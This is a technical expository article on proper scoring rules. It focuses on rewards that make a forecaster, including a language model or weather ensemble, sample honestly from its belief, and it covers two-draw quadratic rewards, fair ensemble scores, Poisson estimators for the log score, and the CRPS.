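# Proper scoring rules for probability reports made of samples

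## What makes a score for probability reports proper

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's reward or penalty based on its report and the outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, forecasting sites use them to rank their members, and machine-learning researchers use them to test and train models. The classical theory assumes that the forecaster states a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. But a forecaster can also report by producing samples. For example, a weather centre issues a set of simulated runs, some wet and some dry, and a language model gives differing answers when asked the same question many times. Which rewards make such a forecaster sample from the probability distribution it believes?

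An answer needs a standard of honesty, and the theory for stated numbers supplies one. Let p be the forecaster's belief, so that p_y is the probability it assigns to outcome y, and let q be its report. Once y has occurred the forecaster receives S(q, y), a reward to be maximised. Beforehand it can only work out an average, weighting the reward for each outcome by its own belief:

S(q; p) = Σ_y p_y S(q, y)

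This average is the expected score of report q under belief p. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every belief p and every report q, which means that no report has a better expected score than the true belief. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every report the same score is proper but useless.

The inequality can also be read with p as the distribution that generates the outcomes and q as a statistical model of it. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) gives both readings: a forecaster cannot expect to gain by misreporting, and a model gets the best expected score only when it matches the data distribution. The second reading applies when engineers train a model on a score, and it holds whether or not the model has beliefs.

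Notation and sign conventions vary between papers. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat scores as rewards and write P for the report and Q for the belief. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) treat scores as losses to be minimised, which is the convention in most of the recent literature, and acknowledge that "loss function" would then be the better name.

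### Two scores that pass and one that fails

The subject began with weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The result was the quadratic or Brier score, which as a reward is

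S(q, y) = 2q_y − Σ_j q_j²

The first term pays for probability placed on what happened. The second charges for concentration, whatever happens. For a yes/no event, with p now the belief in "yes" and q the reported probability of "yes", two lines show that the score is strictly proper:

expected reward = 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)²

= p² + (1 − p)² − 2(q − p)²

The report q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.58. Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected score to 0.50, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.40.

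Many authors write the same score as a squared error, (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The reward above equals one minus twice that loss, so the incentive is the same. The factor of two often confuses people comparing published Brier scores. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecasting software package scoringrules, notes that with two categories the many-category formula gives twice the score of the yes/no formula.

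The log score, S(q, y) = log q_y, is simpler still. For a yes/no event the expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), whose slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) is zero only at q = p. The log score is also strictly proper. Unlike the quadratic score, it depends on the report only through the probability of the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the logarithm is essentially the only proper score with this feature. Also unlike the quadratic score, its penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting site, calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gave probability zero to what happened would score minus infinity, and the site keeps yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

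A newcomer to the problem would probably invent neither formula. The natural idea is to pay the forecaster q_y, the probability it gave to the outcome. More probability on the truth brings more money, which sounds fair. Take a belief of 0.7 again. The expected payment for reporting q is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

and this rises all the way to q = 1. Honesty earns 0.58 and a false claim of certainty earns 0.70. With more than two outcomes the expectation is Σ_y p_y q_y, and the forecaster does best by putting everything on the single most probable outcome. Metaculus makes the point with a fair die and the question whether it will land on six: under this linear rule a forecast of 5% averages 0.80, while the correct 17% averages 0.72. Under the log score the correct forecast comes out ahead, at −0.45 against −0.54.

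Rewarding a single sample for matching the outcome is equivalent to using the linear rule. If a mechanism draws one answer from q and receives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected score when y occurs is q_y. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes this kind of reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as a standard choice in training language models to reason. It doesn't discourage honesty on an arithmetic problem whose one right answer is known in advance, because the distribution to be matched gives that answer probability 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the reward favours a model that gives its best guess every time.

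The zero-one score is proper, unlike the linear score, but not strictly proper. It is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 therefore gets the same score by reporting 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99. Misreporting never improves the expected score, but many false reports do as well as the true one.

### Every proper score is a set of tangents to a convex curve

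Infinitely many scores are proper, and one theorem describes them all. McCarthy stated it for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Hendrickson and Buehler generalised it with convex analysis in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcome spaces.

For a fixed report q, the expected score Σ_y p_y S(q, y) is a straight line in the belief p (a plane, with more than two outcomes). Each possible report gives one such line, and at each belief the forecaster picks the highest. The best attainable expected score, G(p), is therefore the maximum of a family of straight lines, so it is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Under a proper score, the report q = p is always among the best, so the line for report q touches G at q and lies on or below it everywhere else, which makes the line a tangent to G at q.

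The argument also runs backwards. Start from any convex curve G, draw the tangent at the reported q, and read the payments off the tangent at the points where one outcome is certain. For a yes/no event this gives

S(q, yes) = G(q) + (1 − q) G′(q)

S(q, no) = G(q) − q G′(q)

and for any finite number of outcomes

S(q, y) = G(q) + G′_y(q) − Σ_j q_j G′_j(q)

where G′_j is the slope of G in the direction of outcome j. (At a kink any supporting line will serve, and the theorem sets aside scores that take infinite values, except minus infinity for an outcome with reported probability zero.) The score is proper exactly when G is convex, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. For losses the picture is upside down, and Waghmare and Ziegel accordingly state the theorem with a concave function.

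For example, the quadratic score has G(q) = q² + (1 − q)² on yes/no events. At q = 0.7, the curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8. The tangent at that point reaches 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 at q = 1 (certainty of "yes") and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 at q = 0 (certainty of "no"). These are the scores that the quadratic formula gives a report of 0.7 when the outcome is "yes" and "no", respectively.

The same picture shows why the linear rule is not proper. An honest forecaster with belief 0.7 also expects a score of 0.58 under this rule, so the line for that report passes through the same point on the curve. But the line runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so its slope is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and it cuts through the curve. At belief 0.7, the lines for more extreme reports are higher. The quadratic score's penalty for concentration tilts the line until it is a tangent.

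The vertical distance at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at q is the expected score lost by reporting q while believing p. For the quadratic score, it is the squared distance Σ_j (p_j − q_j)². For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j). An honest report has zero expected loss under every strictly proper score, so choosing among these scores means choosing how large the loss is for each possible error.

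### Properness, calibration and accuracy

Properness is a property of the score: forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting something other than what they believe, even if that belief is poor. Calibration depends on how forecasts match outcomes. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A good average score requires forecasts to be both calibrated and informative.

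Suppose half of all days are unsettled, with a true rain chance of 0.5, and half are settled, with a chance of 0.1. The table below lists four forecasters' reports, with their long-run average rewards in the last two columns.

| Forecaster | Report, unsettled days | Report, settled days | Calibrated? | Quadratic reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall rate | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.58 | −0.61 |
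| Knows the true chances | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes | 0.66 | −0.51 |
| Expects too much rain | 0.8 | 0.2 | no | 0.56 | −0.64 |
| Too sure of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.001 | no | 0.65 | −0.69 |

All four forecasters may be honest. The first is calibrated but not very informative. The third can tell the two kinds of day apart but still scores worse than the first because its beliefs are inaccurate. The fourth does better than the first on the quadratic score but worse on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with infinite data. They see no way to avoid this, so whoever picks the score has to decide which errors matter.

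*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, separates an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the forecast that the available documents would justify and the one justified by what the agent has read. The reporting gap is the difference between the forecast justified by what the agent has read and the one it reports. Under a strictly proper score, the best report is the one with no reporting gap, however little the agent has read.

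*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120b, with five strictly proper scores as the reward, holding the data, the optimiser and the number of training steps fixed. All five scores have the same optimum in theory, but the trained models differed. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at ranking events that happened above events that did not. The model trained on the log score had the best log score and the smallest calibration error. A finite training run stops short of the optimum, and the shape of G influences where it stops.

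### What incentive compatibility adds

Properness is a property of the scoring formula alone. An arrangement is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is in the forecaster's interest once the payment and the rules of reporting are also counted, which requires more than a proper score. First, the forecaster must care about the expected score. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* explicitly assumes this when it says that a proper rule reveals the belief of a forecaster who maximises expected utility, with the score standing for utility. People who dislike risk, or who want to come first in a contest, may maximise something else. Second, there must be no outside reward for misreporting. For example, a consultant whose client prefers bold forecasts has a reason to exaggerate that no scoring formula removes.

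The way scores are combined can also make a proper score improper. Metaculus averages a forecaster's log score over the life of a question, and some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Suppose a similar question lasts two days, and the event has a 0.2 chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 0.2 chance on the second. The honest opening forecast is 0.36. If the site averaged only over days on which the question was still open, the first day's forecast would get full weight if the event happened that day and half weight otherwise. The weighted chance of "yes" would be 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, against 0.32 for "no", so the best opening forecast under any strictly proper score would be 0.28/0.60, or about 0.47. Metaculus prevents this by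 counting the time after an early resolution as zeros, which gives each day the same weight whatever happens.

Rescaling can also make a proper score improper. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

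### Three kinds of report

So far the report has been q itself, written out in numbers. Samples come in two forms, and rewards act on them differently.

A mechanism can draw samples independently from a fixed distribution q, in which case the forecaster, or whoever trains the mechanism, controls only q. Or a forecaster can choose a list of answers, selecting each in view of the others. If three horses in a race have chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, three independent draws from these probabilities will all name the favourite with probability 0.7³, about 34%. A person with three guesses would name all three horses, which is sensible but doesn't show that the favourite's chance is 0.7.

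Language models can report in all of these ways, sometimes in forms that are easy to confuse. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three methods for getting a distribution of survey answers from a model: reading the probabilities it computes for the next token (the next word or piece of a word), asking it to state percentages, and telling it to write 30 samples at once as a string of digits. The model produces each digit in the string with the earlier ones in its context, so the digits can depend on one another even though they look like 30 independent draws. For the purpose of incentives, the string is closer to a chosen list.

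A model's stated and sampled distributions can also disagree. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared them on nine tasks about human behaviour, pooling a model's answers to repeated prompts for one and asking it for the whole distribution for the other. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether unrealistic personas could explain the poorer fit of the sampled distributions. In its baseline, the model answered each survey question 100 times as 100 different invented people, who might not have resembled the real respondents. Drawing the personas from the actual respondents' demographics made no significant difference over 100 questions. A proper score on a model's stated confidence therefore does not guarantee anything about how the model samples, so sampling needs a separate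 reward.

### Why use samples at all

Stated probabilities are convenient to score, but many models can generate outcomes and cannot compute how probable they were. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) distinguishes prescribed models, which come with a formula for the probability of the data, from implicit models, which are only a procedure for generating data. A weather simulator is a natural example of an implicit model. The neural forecasters in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) are also implicit, since they turn each set of random numbers into one sample of possible weather. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) likewise treats the forecast distribution of such a network as represented only by its samples.

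Language models are a less obvious case, since they do compute a probability for every token they write. The difficulty appears when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of answer a is a sum over every line of reasoning z that could have led there:

q_a = Σ_z P(z) P(a | z)

Generating an answer requires only one reasoning path z, but computing q_a requires summing over all of them, and there are far too many to list. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) approximates the sum with a limited set of paths and scores each candidate answer under every path in the set. *Sample What You Say* (2026) needs a similar sum even without hidden reasoning, because differently worded responses can express the same outcome. It defines the model's probability for an outcome as the total probability of all responses that a parser would read as that outcome.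 In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), the model generates continuous vectors instead of words. Its likelihood is intractable, and its training objective is a strictly proper score that can be estimated from samples.

For independent draws the definition of properness needs only a small extension. Let x_1, …, x_k be k draws from q, and let R(x_1, …, x_k; y) be the reward when y occurs. The expectation now averages over two sources of chance, the draws and the outcome:

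V(q; p) = E[R(x_1, …, x_k; y)], with each x_i drawn from q and y drawn from p

The reward is proper for sampling if V(p; p) ≥ V(q; p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only at q = p. Neither the forecaster nor the person paying the reward has to know q_y for any outcome.

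## How many samples a proper score needs

### One draw is never enough

The simplest reward for samples uses a single draw. The mechanism draws x from q and pays R(x; y), a reward to be maximised, where R can be any table of payments at all. Under belief p, a sample x has an expected payment of r_x = Σ_y p_y R(x; y), so the expected reward for sampling from q is

V(q; p) = Σ_x q_x r_x

This is an average of the numbers r_x, weighted by q. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a forecaster that always produces the outcome with the largest r_x does at least as well as one that samples from its belief. Therefore, no one-draw reward is strictly proper.

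Paying more for one correct outcome than another only moves the belief at which the forecaster switches between them. Suppose a correct sample of rain pays 3 and a correct sample of dry weather pays 1. If the forecaster believes rain has probability p, producing rain earns 3p on average and producing dry weather earns 1 − p. The forecaster therefore always produces rain if p is above 0.25 and never produces it if p is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25, every way of sampling earns the same. A one-draw reward is proper even in the weak sense only if all the r_x are equal at every belief, which requires a payment that doesn't depend on the sample.

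*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) began the general study of proper losses for models that an evaluator can only sample. It states the one-draw result for any number of observed outcomes. The argument uses only linearity in q, so the result holds even if the mechanism is given many outcomes or the exact p.

### Frequencies are noisier than probabilities

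It doesn't work to score the frequencies of outcomes in several draws as if they were stated probabilities, because the counts are noisy. If 5 of 50 weather runs are wet, for example, this method scores the forecast as a 10 per cent chance of rain.

Take a yes/no event, let f be the share of "yes" among k independent draws, and let the loss, to be minimised, be (f − 1)² if the event happens and f² if it does not. The frequency f has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/k, so the expected loss is

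(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/k

The first term is smallest at q = p, and the forecaster has no influence on the second. The third is the variance of the frequency, which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster can therefore lower its loss by sampling from a more extreme distribution than it believes. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = p − (1/2 − p)/(k − 1)

and for p below one half the best q is 0 whenever this formula comes out negative.

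For a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads, an example Frongillo and colleagues also use, the best q with ten draws is about 0.056. Leaving out the constant p(1 − p), the expected loss is 0.0090 for honest sampling and 0.0072 for sampling with the best q. With five draws or fewer, the best policy is never to produce heads. The best q rises to 0.079 with twenty draws and 0.096 with a hundred, so the distortion shrinks with more samples but does not disappear. In general, the forecaster should never produce an event whose chance is below 1/(2k). With N possible outcomes, the best policy is q_x = (k p_x − 1/N)/(k − 1), as long as none of these values is negative. Outcomes more probable than 1/N are then produced more often than under honest sampling, and less probable ones less often.

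The same bias can occur in training language models. *Sample What You Say* trains a model to match a known target distribution by estimating, from a group of k samples, how often the model produces each outcome. If the estimate for a sample counts that sample itself, the expected update is biased, by an amount of order 1/k, towards putting more probability on fewer outcomes. Counting only the other samples in the group removes this bias. The paper also analyses scoring the whole group by the total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences) between the sample frequencies and the target. For some targets, a model that never produces outcomes rarer than 1/k scores better than one that samples from the target exactly.

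Some forecasters use raw frequencies on purpose. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, scores its ensembles with the plain Brier score, without the available corrections, on the ground that it is evaluating the probabilities from an ensemble of one specific size. That makes sense if users will read the frequencies as probabilities. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) argues for a correction when the ensembles being compared differ in size, or when the distribution behind the ensemble is the object of interest. The second condition applies to a reward meant to induce honest sampling.

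### Correcting for the noise

The extra term q(1 − q)/k depends on the unknown q, but the samples give an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one whose average equals the true value for every q. The average of f(1 − f) is q(1 − q)(k − 1)/k, so f(1 − f)/(k − 1) is such an estimate. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) uses this estimate to correct tests of whether forecast probabilities agree with observed frequencies, and finds on synthetic data that it closely matches the true noise. Subtracting the estimate from the squared error leaves a loss with expectation (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which only honest sampling minimises. With more than two outcomes, Frongillo and colleagues subtract one such estimate for each outcome.

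Weather forecasters call scores with this property "fair". Following Ferro, *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) describes fair scores as proper rules that account for the ensemble's finite size and reward members that behave like draws from the distribution of the observations.

The correction needs at least two draws, since one draw contains no information about spread and the formula divides by k − 1. It also has a simple reading. If c of the k draws are wrong, the corrected loss works out as

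c(c − 1) / (k(k − 1))

which is the share of pairs of draws in which both members are wrong. If it stays dry, for example, one wet run among ten costs nothing, and five wet runs cost 20/90, or about 0.22. Pairs are the natural unit for the quadratic score, and a single pair is enough.

### A strictly proper reward from two draws

For any number of possible outcomes, draw x_1 and x_2 independently from q and pay

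R = 1[x_1 = y] + 1[x_2 = y] − 1[x_1 = x_2]

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses this formula to evaluate text generators.

To find its expectation, fix the outcome y. Each draw matches y with probability q_y. The two draws are independent, so both equal j with probability q_j², and they collide with probability Σ_j q_j². The expected reward is therefore

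2q_y − Σ_j q_j²

which is the quadratic score of the stated report q, so the reward is strictly proper. Truthful sampling earns Σ_j p_j² on average, and sampling from q instead loses the squared distance Σ_j (p_j − q_j)², just as stating q would.

Suppose three horses have chances p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table compares the expected two-draw reward with the expected reward for a single match.

| Sampling distribution q | One draw, 1 for a match | Two-draw reward |
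|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), truthful | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| (1, 0, 0), always the favourite | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), sharpened | 0.53 | 0.395 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), even | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Subtracting a point for agreement does not penalise a forecaster for being consistently right, because two correct draws score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as one correct draw and one wrong one. Two different wrong draws score 0. The forecaster scores −1 only when it gives the same wrong answer twice, which happens often if it always names the favourite. The rule depends on the draws being independent. A forecaster that could choose the two samples together would name the first two horses and expect 0.9.

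With k draws, the mechanism can average the reward over every pair, which reduces the noise without changing the expectation. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study payments to two people whose answers can be compared only with each other. They prove that averaging an estimator over all orderings of its samples gives the unbiased estimator with the lowest variance for that number of samples. The same reasoning favours averaging over all pairs here.

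### Fixed numbers of draws give polynomials

Two draws can reproduce the quadratic score, but other scores might need more, and for some no finite number might be enough. Frongillo and colleagues determined how many draws a score needs.

Let D(q, p) be the expected loss when samples are drawn from q and the true distribution is p. They call D a proper divergence if D(p, p) ≤ D(q, p) for all p and q. The squared distance Σ_j (q_j − p_j)² is an example. A formula applied to n independent draws from q implements D if its expected value equals D(q, p) for every q. Their theorem, for finitely many outcomes, is that n draws can implement a proper divergence if and only if, for each fixed p, the divergence is a polynomial of degree at most n in the probabilities q_j. This means that no term multiplies more than n of these probabilities together, counting repeats.

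The proof turns on what an average over samples looks like. With n draws, the expected value of any formula L is

Σ L(x_1, …, x_n) q_{x_1} q_{x_2} ⋯ q_{x_n}

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of draws. This is a finite sum of products of n probabilities, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n, however ingenious L may be.

Conversely, any product of probabilities is the chance of some pattern of draws. For example, q_a² q_b is the chance that the first two draws are a and the third is b, so a score of 1 for that pattern and 0 otherwise has expectation q_a² q_b. Weighted sums of such scores can have any polynomial in the probabilities as their expectation. If there are more draws than the pattern needs, the score can instead be c_a(c_a − 1)c_b / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)), where c_a and c_b are the counts of a and b among all n draws. This has the same expectation and the smallest variance.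 Frongillo and colleagues take these facts from the classical theory of unbiased estimation, in which Kolmogorov had characterised the functions that a fixed number of draws can estimate without bias in 1950.

The one-draw impossibility is the case n = 1, where the polynomial is linear. The sum of fourth powers Σ_j (q_j − p_j)⁴ needs four draws. No fixed number of draws is enough for total variation distance, because it has a corner at q_j = p_j, which a polynomial cannot have.

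So far the mechanism could use p itself in its formula. A forecaster's employer usually sees only one outcome drawn from p. Each observed outcome supplies one factor of p, just as each draw supplies one factor of q, so with m outcomes the divergence must also be a polynomial of degree at most m in p. The squared distance contains p_j², so implementing it exactly takes two outcomes as well as two draws. But the term Σ_j p_j² does not affect the forecaster's choice and can be dropped. This leaves Σ_j q_j² − 2Σ_j p_j q_j, which is minus the expected two-draw reward and needs only one outcome because it is linear in p.

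In general, the objectives available from n draws and one outcome are the expected scores of ordinary proper scoring rules that happen to be polynomials of degree at most n in the report. The tangent construction for proper scores therefore turns into a recipe: choose a strictly convex polynomial G and translate its tangent payments into patterns of draws. Taking G(q) = Σ_j q_j³ leads to the score 3q_y² − 2Σ_j q_j³ and so to a reward from three draws,

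R = 3 · 1[x_1 = x_2 = y] − 2 · 1[x_1 = x_2 = x_3]

For the three horses, truthful sampling has an expected reward of 0.244 and always naming the favourite has −0.2.

### The log score is out of reach

The log score is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws can implement it. With n draws and finitely many outcomes, only finitely many samples can occur, and the formula gives each a finite score. The expected score must lie between the smallest and largest of these, but log q_y falls without limit as q_y approaches zero. Keeping every q_y above 0.001 would not help, because the logarithm doesn't equal a polynomial on any interval.

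Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, use a slot machine to illustrate the difficulty. After 100 losing bets, a gambler knows that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but cannot tell whether it is 1%, 0.1% or zero. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to play again, because the expected winnings depend linearly on the chance, but it is very large on a logarithmic scale.

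The usual fixes don't make honest reporting the best policy. The logarithm of the match frequency m/k is minus infinity when no sample matches, which can happen whenever q_y is below 1. Van Opheusden and colleagues use log((m + 1)/(k + 1)) in their comparisons as a representative estimate from a fixed number of draws. Suppose it were used as a reward, with ten draws and a forecaster who believes a yes/no event has probability 0.1. If none of the draws is a "yes", changing one to "yes" gains log 2 if the event happens and loses log(11/10) if it does not. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.086. Further "yes" draws gain less and lose more, so the best policy is never to sample the event. The same is true of any event the forecaster thinks is less than about 12% likely.

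More draws reduce the bias, but only once k is well above 1/q_y, and the designer doesn't know q_y. Van Opheusden and colleagues, who fit models of human behaviour, describe an experiment of about 500 trials in which the participant responds at random 1% of the time. The model gives most responses a probability of at least 0.5, so a draw or two will usually match them. A gross error made during a lapse has a probability of about 0.005 and takes about 200 draws to match, so a fixed number of draws large enough for these errors is far more than most trials need.

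The number of samples needed depends on whether the shape of the forecast distribution is known. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* assumes that the distribution is normal, so only its mean and variance are unknown, and derives an unbiased log score from an ensemble of fixed size. The theorem, by contrast, concerns forecasters who may use any distribution over a finite set of outcomes.

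### A random number of draws

Frongillo and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by making the number of samples random. The mechanism draws N from a Poisson distribution with mean α, the standard distribution for counts of independent events such as calls arriving at a switchboard, and then draws N samples from q. The number T of samples that differ from y then also has a Poisson distribution, with mean α(1 − q_y).

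Poisson counts have a convenient property. The product T(T − 1)⋯(T − j + 1), which has j factors, has expectation α^j (1 − q_y)^j, and this holds for every j without limit. A fixed number of draws gives unbiased estimates of powers up to n. Poisson sampling gives all of them, and so also gives infinite series of powers. The logarithm has such a series:

log q_y = −(1 − q_y) − (1 − q_y)²/2 − (1 − q_y)³/3 − …

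Replacing each power by its estimate produces the reward

R = −Σ_{j=1}^{T} T(T − 1)⋯(T − j + 1) / (j α^j)

whose expectation is exactly log q_y. The sum stops at j = T because every later product contains a factor of zero, so any actual sample leads to a finite calculation. One observed outcome is enough. With α = 10, a sample with no misses earns 0, one miss earns −0.1 and ten misses earn −1.91. Matches enter only by not being misses, and a sample that happens to be empty gets the top reward of 0.

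This does not conflict with the boundedness argument, because neither the number of draws nor the possible loss is now bounded. But unbounded losses are also the scheme's weakness. With α = 10, the reward is −62 after twenty misses and about −300,000 after thirty. The last term of the sum alone has size (T − 1)!/α^T, and its square grows with T faster than the probability of such large samples shrinks. The reward therefore has infinite variance for every q_y below 1, whatever α is. It is strictly proper in expectation, but a few unusually large samples can dominate even an average over many rewards. Frongillo and colleagues leave the variance of their losses for later work.

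Other random schemes behave better. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that drawing samples until one matches the outcome gives an unbiased estimate of log q_y, with a variance that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. But a forecaster that can choose its samples could exploit random stopping. Aznag and colleagues give the example of a reporter who raises her pay by avoiding the answer that would end the questioning.

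### Noise and rare matches

A proper score rewards truthful reports on average, but the two-draw reward on any one question can be far from its average. For the three horses, truthful sampling earns 1 with probability 0.676, 0 with probability 0.108 and −1 with probability 0.216, which gives a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. Measuring the mean to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 6,800 such questions, or about 2,100 with ten draws per question and the reward averaged over all pairs. Even scoring exactly stated probabilities with the quadratic rule would take about 1,300, because the outcomes themselves are random. If the belief is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), sampling from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) instead lowers the expected reward by only 0.02, so the incentive to sample truthfully is hard to notice in a short run.

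Aznag and colleagues show that a mechanism can lower the expected number of samples by often skipping the full procedure and paying more when it does run. This keeps the average payment the same but raises its variance.

The number of possible outcomes is a harder problem. Frongillo and colleagues call it "somewhat remarkable" that two draws suffice however large the outcome space is, even for all images of a given size. This is true in expectation, but the reward can take millions of questions to estimate. Suppose that a million outcomes are equally likely. Truthful sampling has an expected two-draw reward of one millionth, while a model that never produces half of the outcomes and samples the rest evenly has an expected reward of zero. The reward differs from zero on only about three questions in a million, so it takes about three million questions for the gap between the two to reach one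 standard error. Larger samples make the penalty for concentration much easier to estimate than the reward for accuracy. A batch of 1,200 draws has about an even chance of containing a repeat, but only a 0.12% chance of containing the outcome that occurs.

One remedy is to group outcomes, for instance by treating all answers with the same meaning as one outcome. Matches become common again, but the reward is then strictly proper only for the probabilities of the groups. It doesn't depend on how the model distributes its samples within a group.

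*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* scores runs of one, two, three and four tokens, counting a run as matched only if every token agrees. It takes the geometric mean of the four average scores and multiplies by 100. Ordinary language models with 281 million and 849 million parameters scored 6.05 and 8.98. Even a perfect model would score well below the nominal maximum of 100 when passages could continue in many ways, because its expected score at each run length is only the collision probability, the chance that two independent continuations match. While the ordinary models trained, the sample-based score had a correlation of −0.966 with their log loss. Exact matching can thus be informative enough for evaluation when averaged over a large body of text.

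The score that trains the paper's own model measures the distances between eight sampled vectors and the target. Samples closer to the target therefore score higher, and every sample provides some information even if none matches the target.

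## Scoring ensembles of numerical forecasts

### From matches to distances

The two-draw quadratic reward depends on exact matches, which never happen when the outcome is a temperature on a continuous scale. Distances can take their place. Draw x_1 and x_2 independently from q and charge the forecaster the loss, to be minimised,

L = ½|x_1 − y| + ½|x_2 − y| − ½|x_1 − x_2|

This is the two-draw reward with each match 1[a = b] replaced by −|a − b|, then halved and turned into a loss. Its average over the draws is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

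CRPS(q, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from q. The first term charges for distance from the outcome, and the second gives back half the typical distance between samples.

Gneiting and Raftery showed that the same score has a second form. Let F(t) be the probability that q gives to values of at most t. Then

CRPS(q, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

For each threshold t, the expression inside the integral is the squared-error Brier loss for the yes/no question "Will the outcome be at most t?". The CRPS adds up these losses over all thresholds. The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. If the forecaster believes the outcome will be at most t with probability P(t), reporting q instead of this belief raises the expected loss by ∫ (F(t) − P(t))² dt. This increase is zero only when the two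 distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

At each threshold, the two-draw loss is 1 if both samples are on the wrong side and 0 otherwise, so the total loss L is the distance from the outcome to the interval between the samples. If the samples are 18 and 22 degrees, the loss is 3 for an outcome of 15 and 0 for an outcome of 19. (The distance to the nearest sample, a different loss, would be 1 in the second case.) A forecaster cannot avoid the loss by sampling very widely, because two independent draws land on the same side of the outcome at least half the time, and widely spread samples then tend to be far from it.

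### Vectors and other measures of similarity

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by using the ordinary straight-line length ‖·‖ in place of the absolute value:

ES(q, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Scoring each number in a vector separately and adding up the CRPS values takes less computation but misses errors in how the numbers vary together. Suppose two towns will either both be at 0 degrees or both be at 10, with equal probability. One forecaster samples from this distribution, and another always samples 0 for one town and 10 for the other, choosing at random which town is cold. Each town's forecast is correct on its own, so both forecasters have an expected total CRPS of 5. The expected energy score is 3.5 for the first forecaster and 6.5 for the second.

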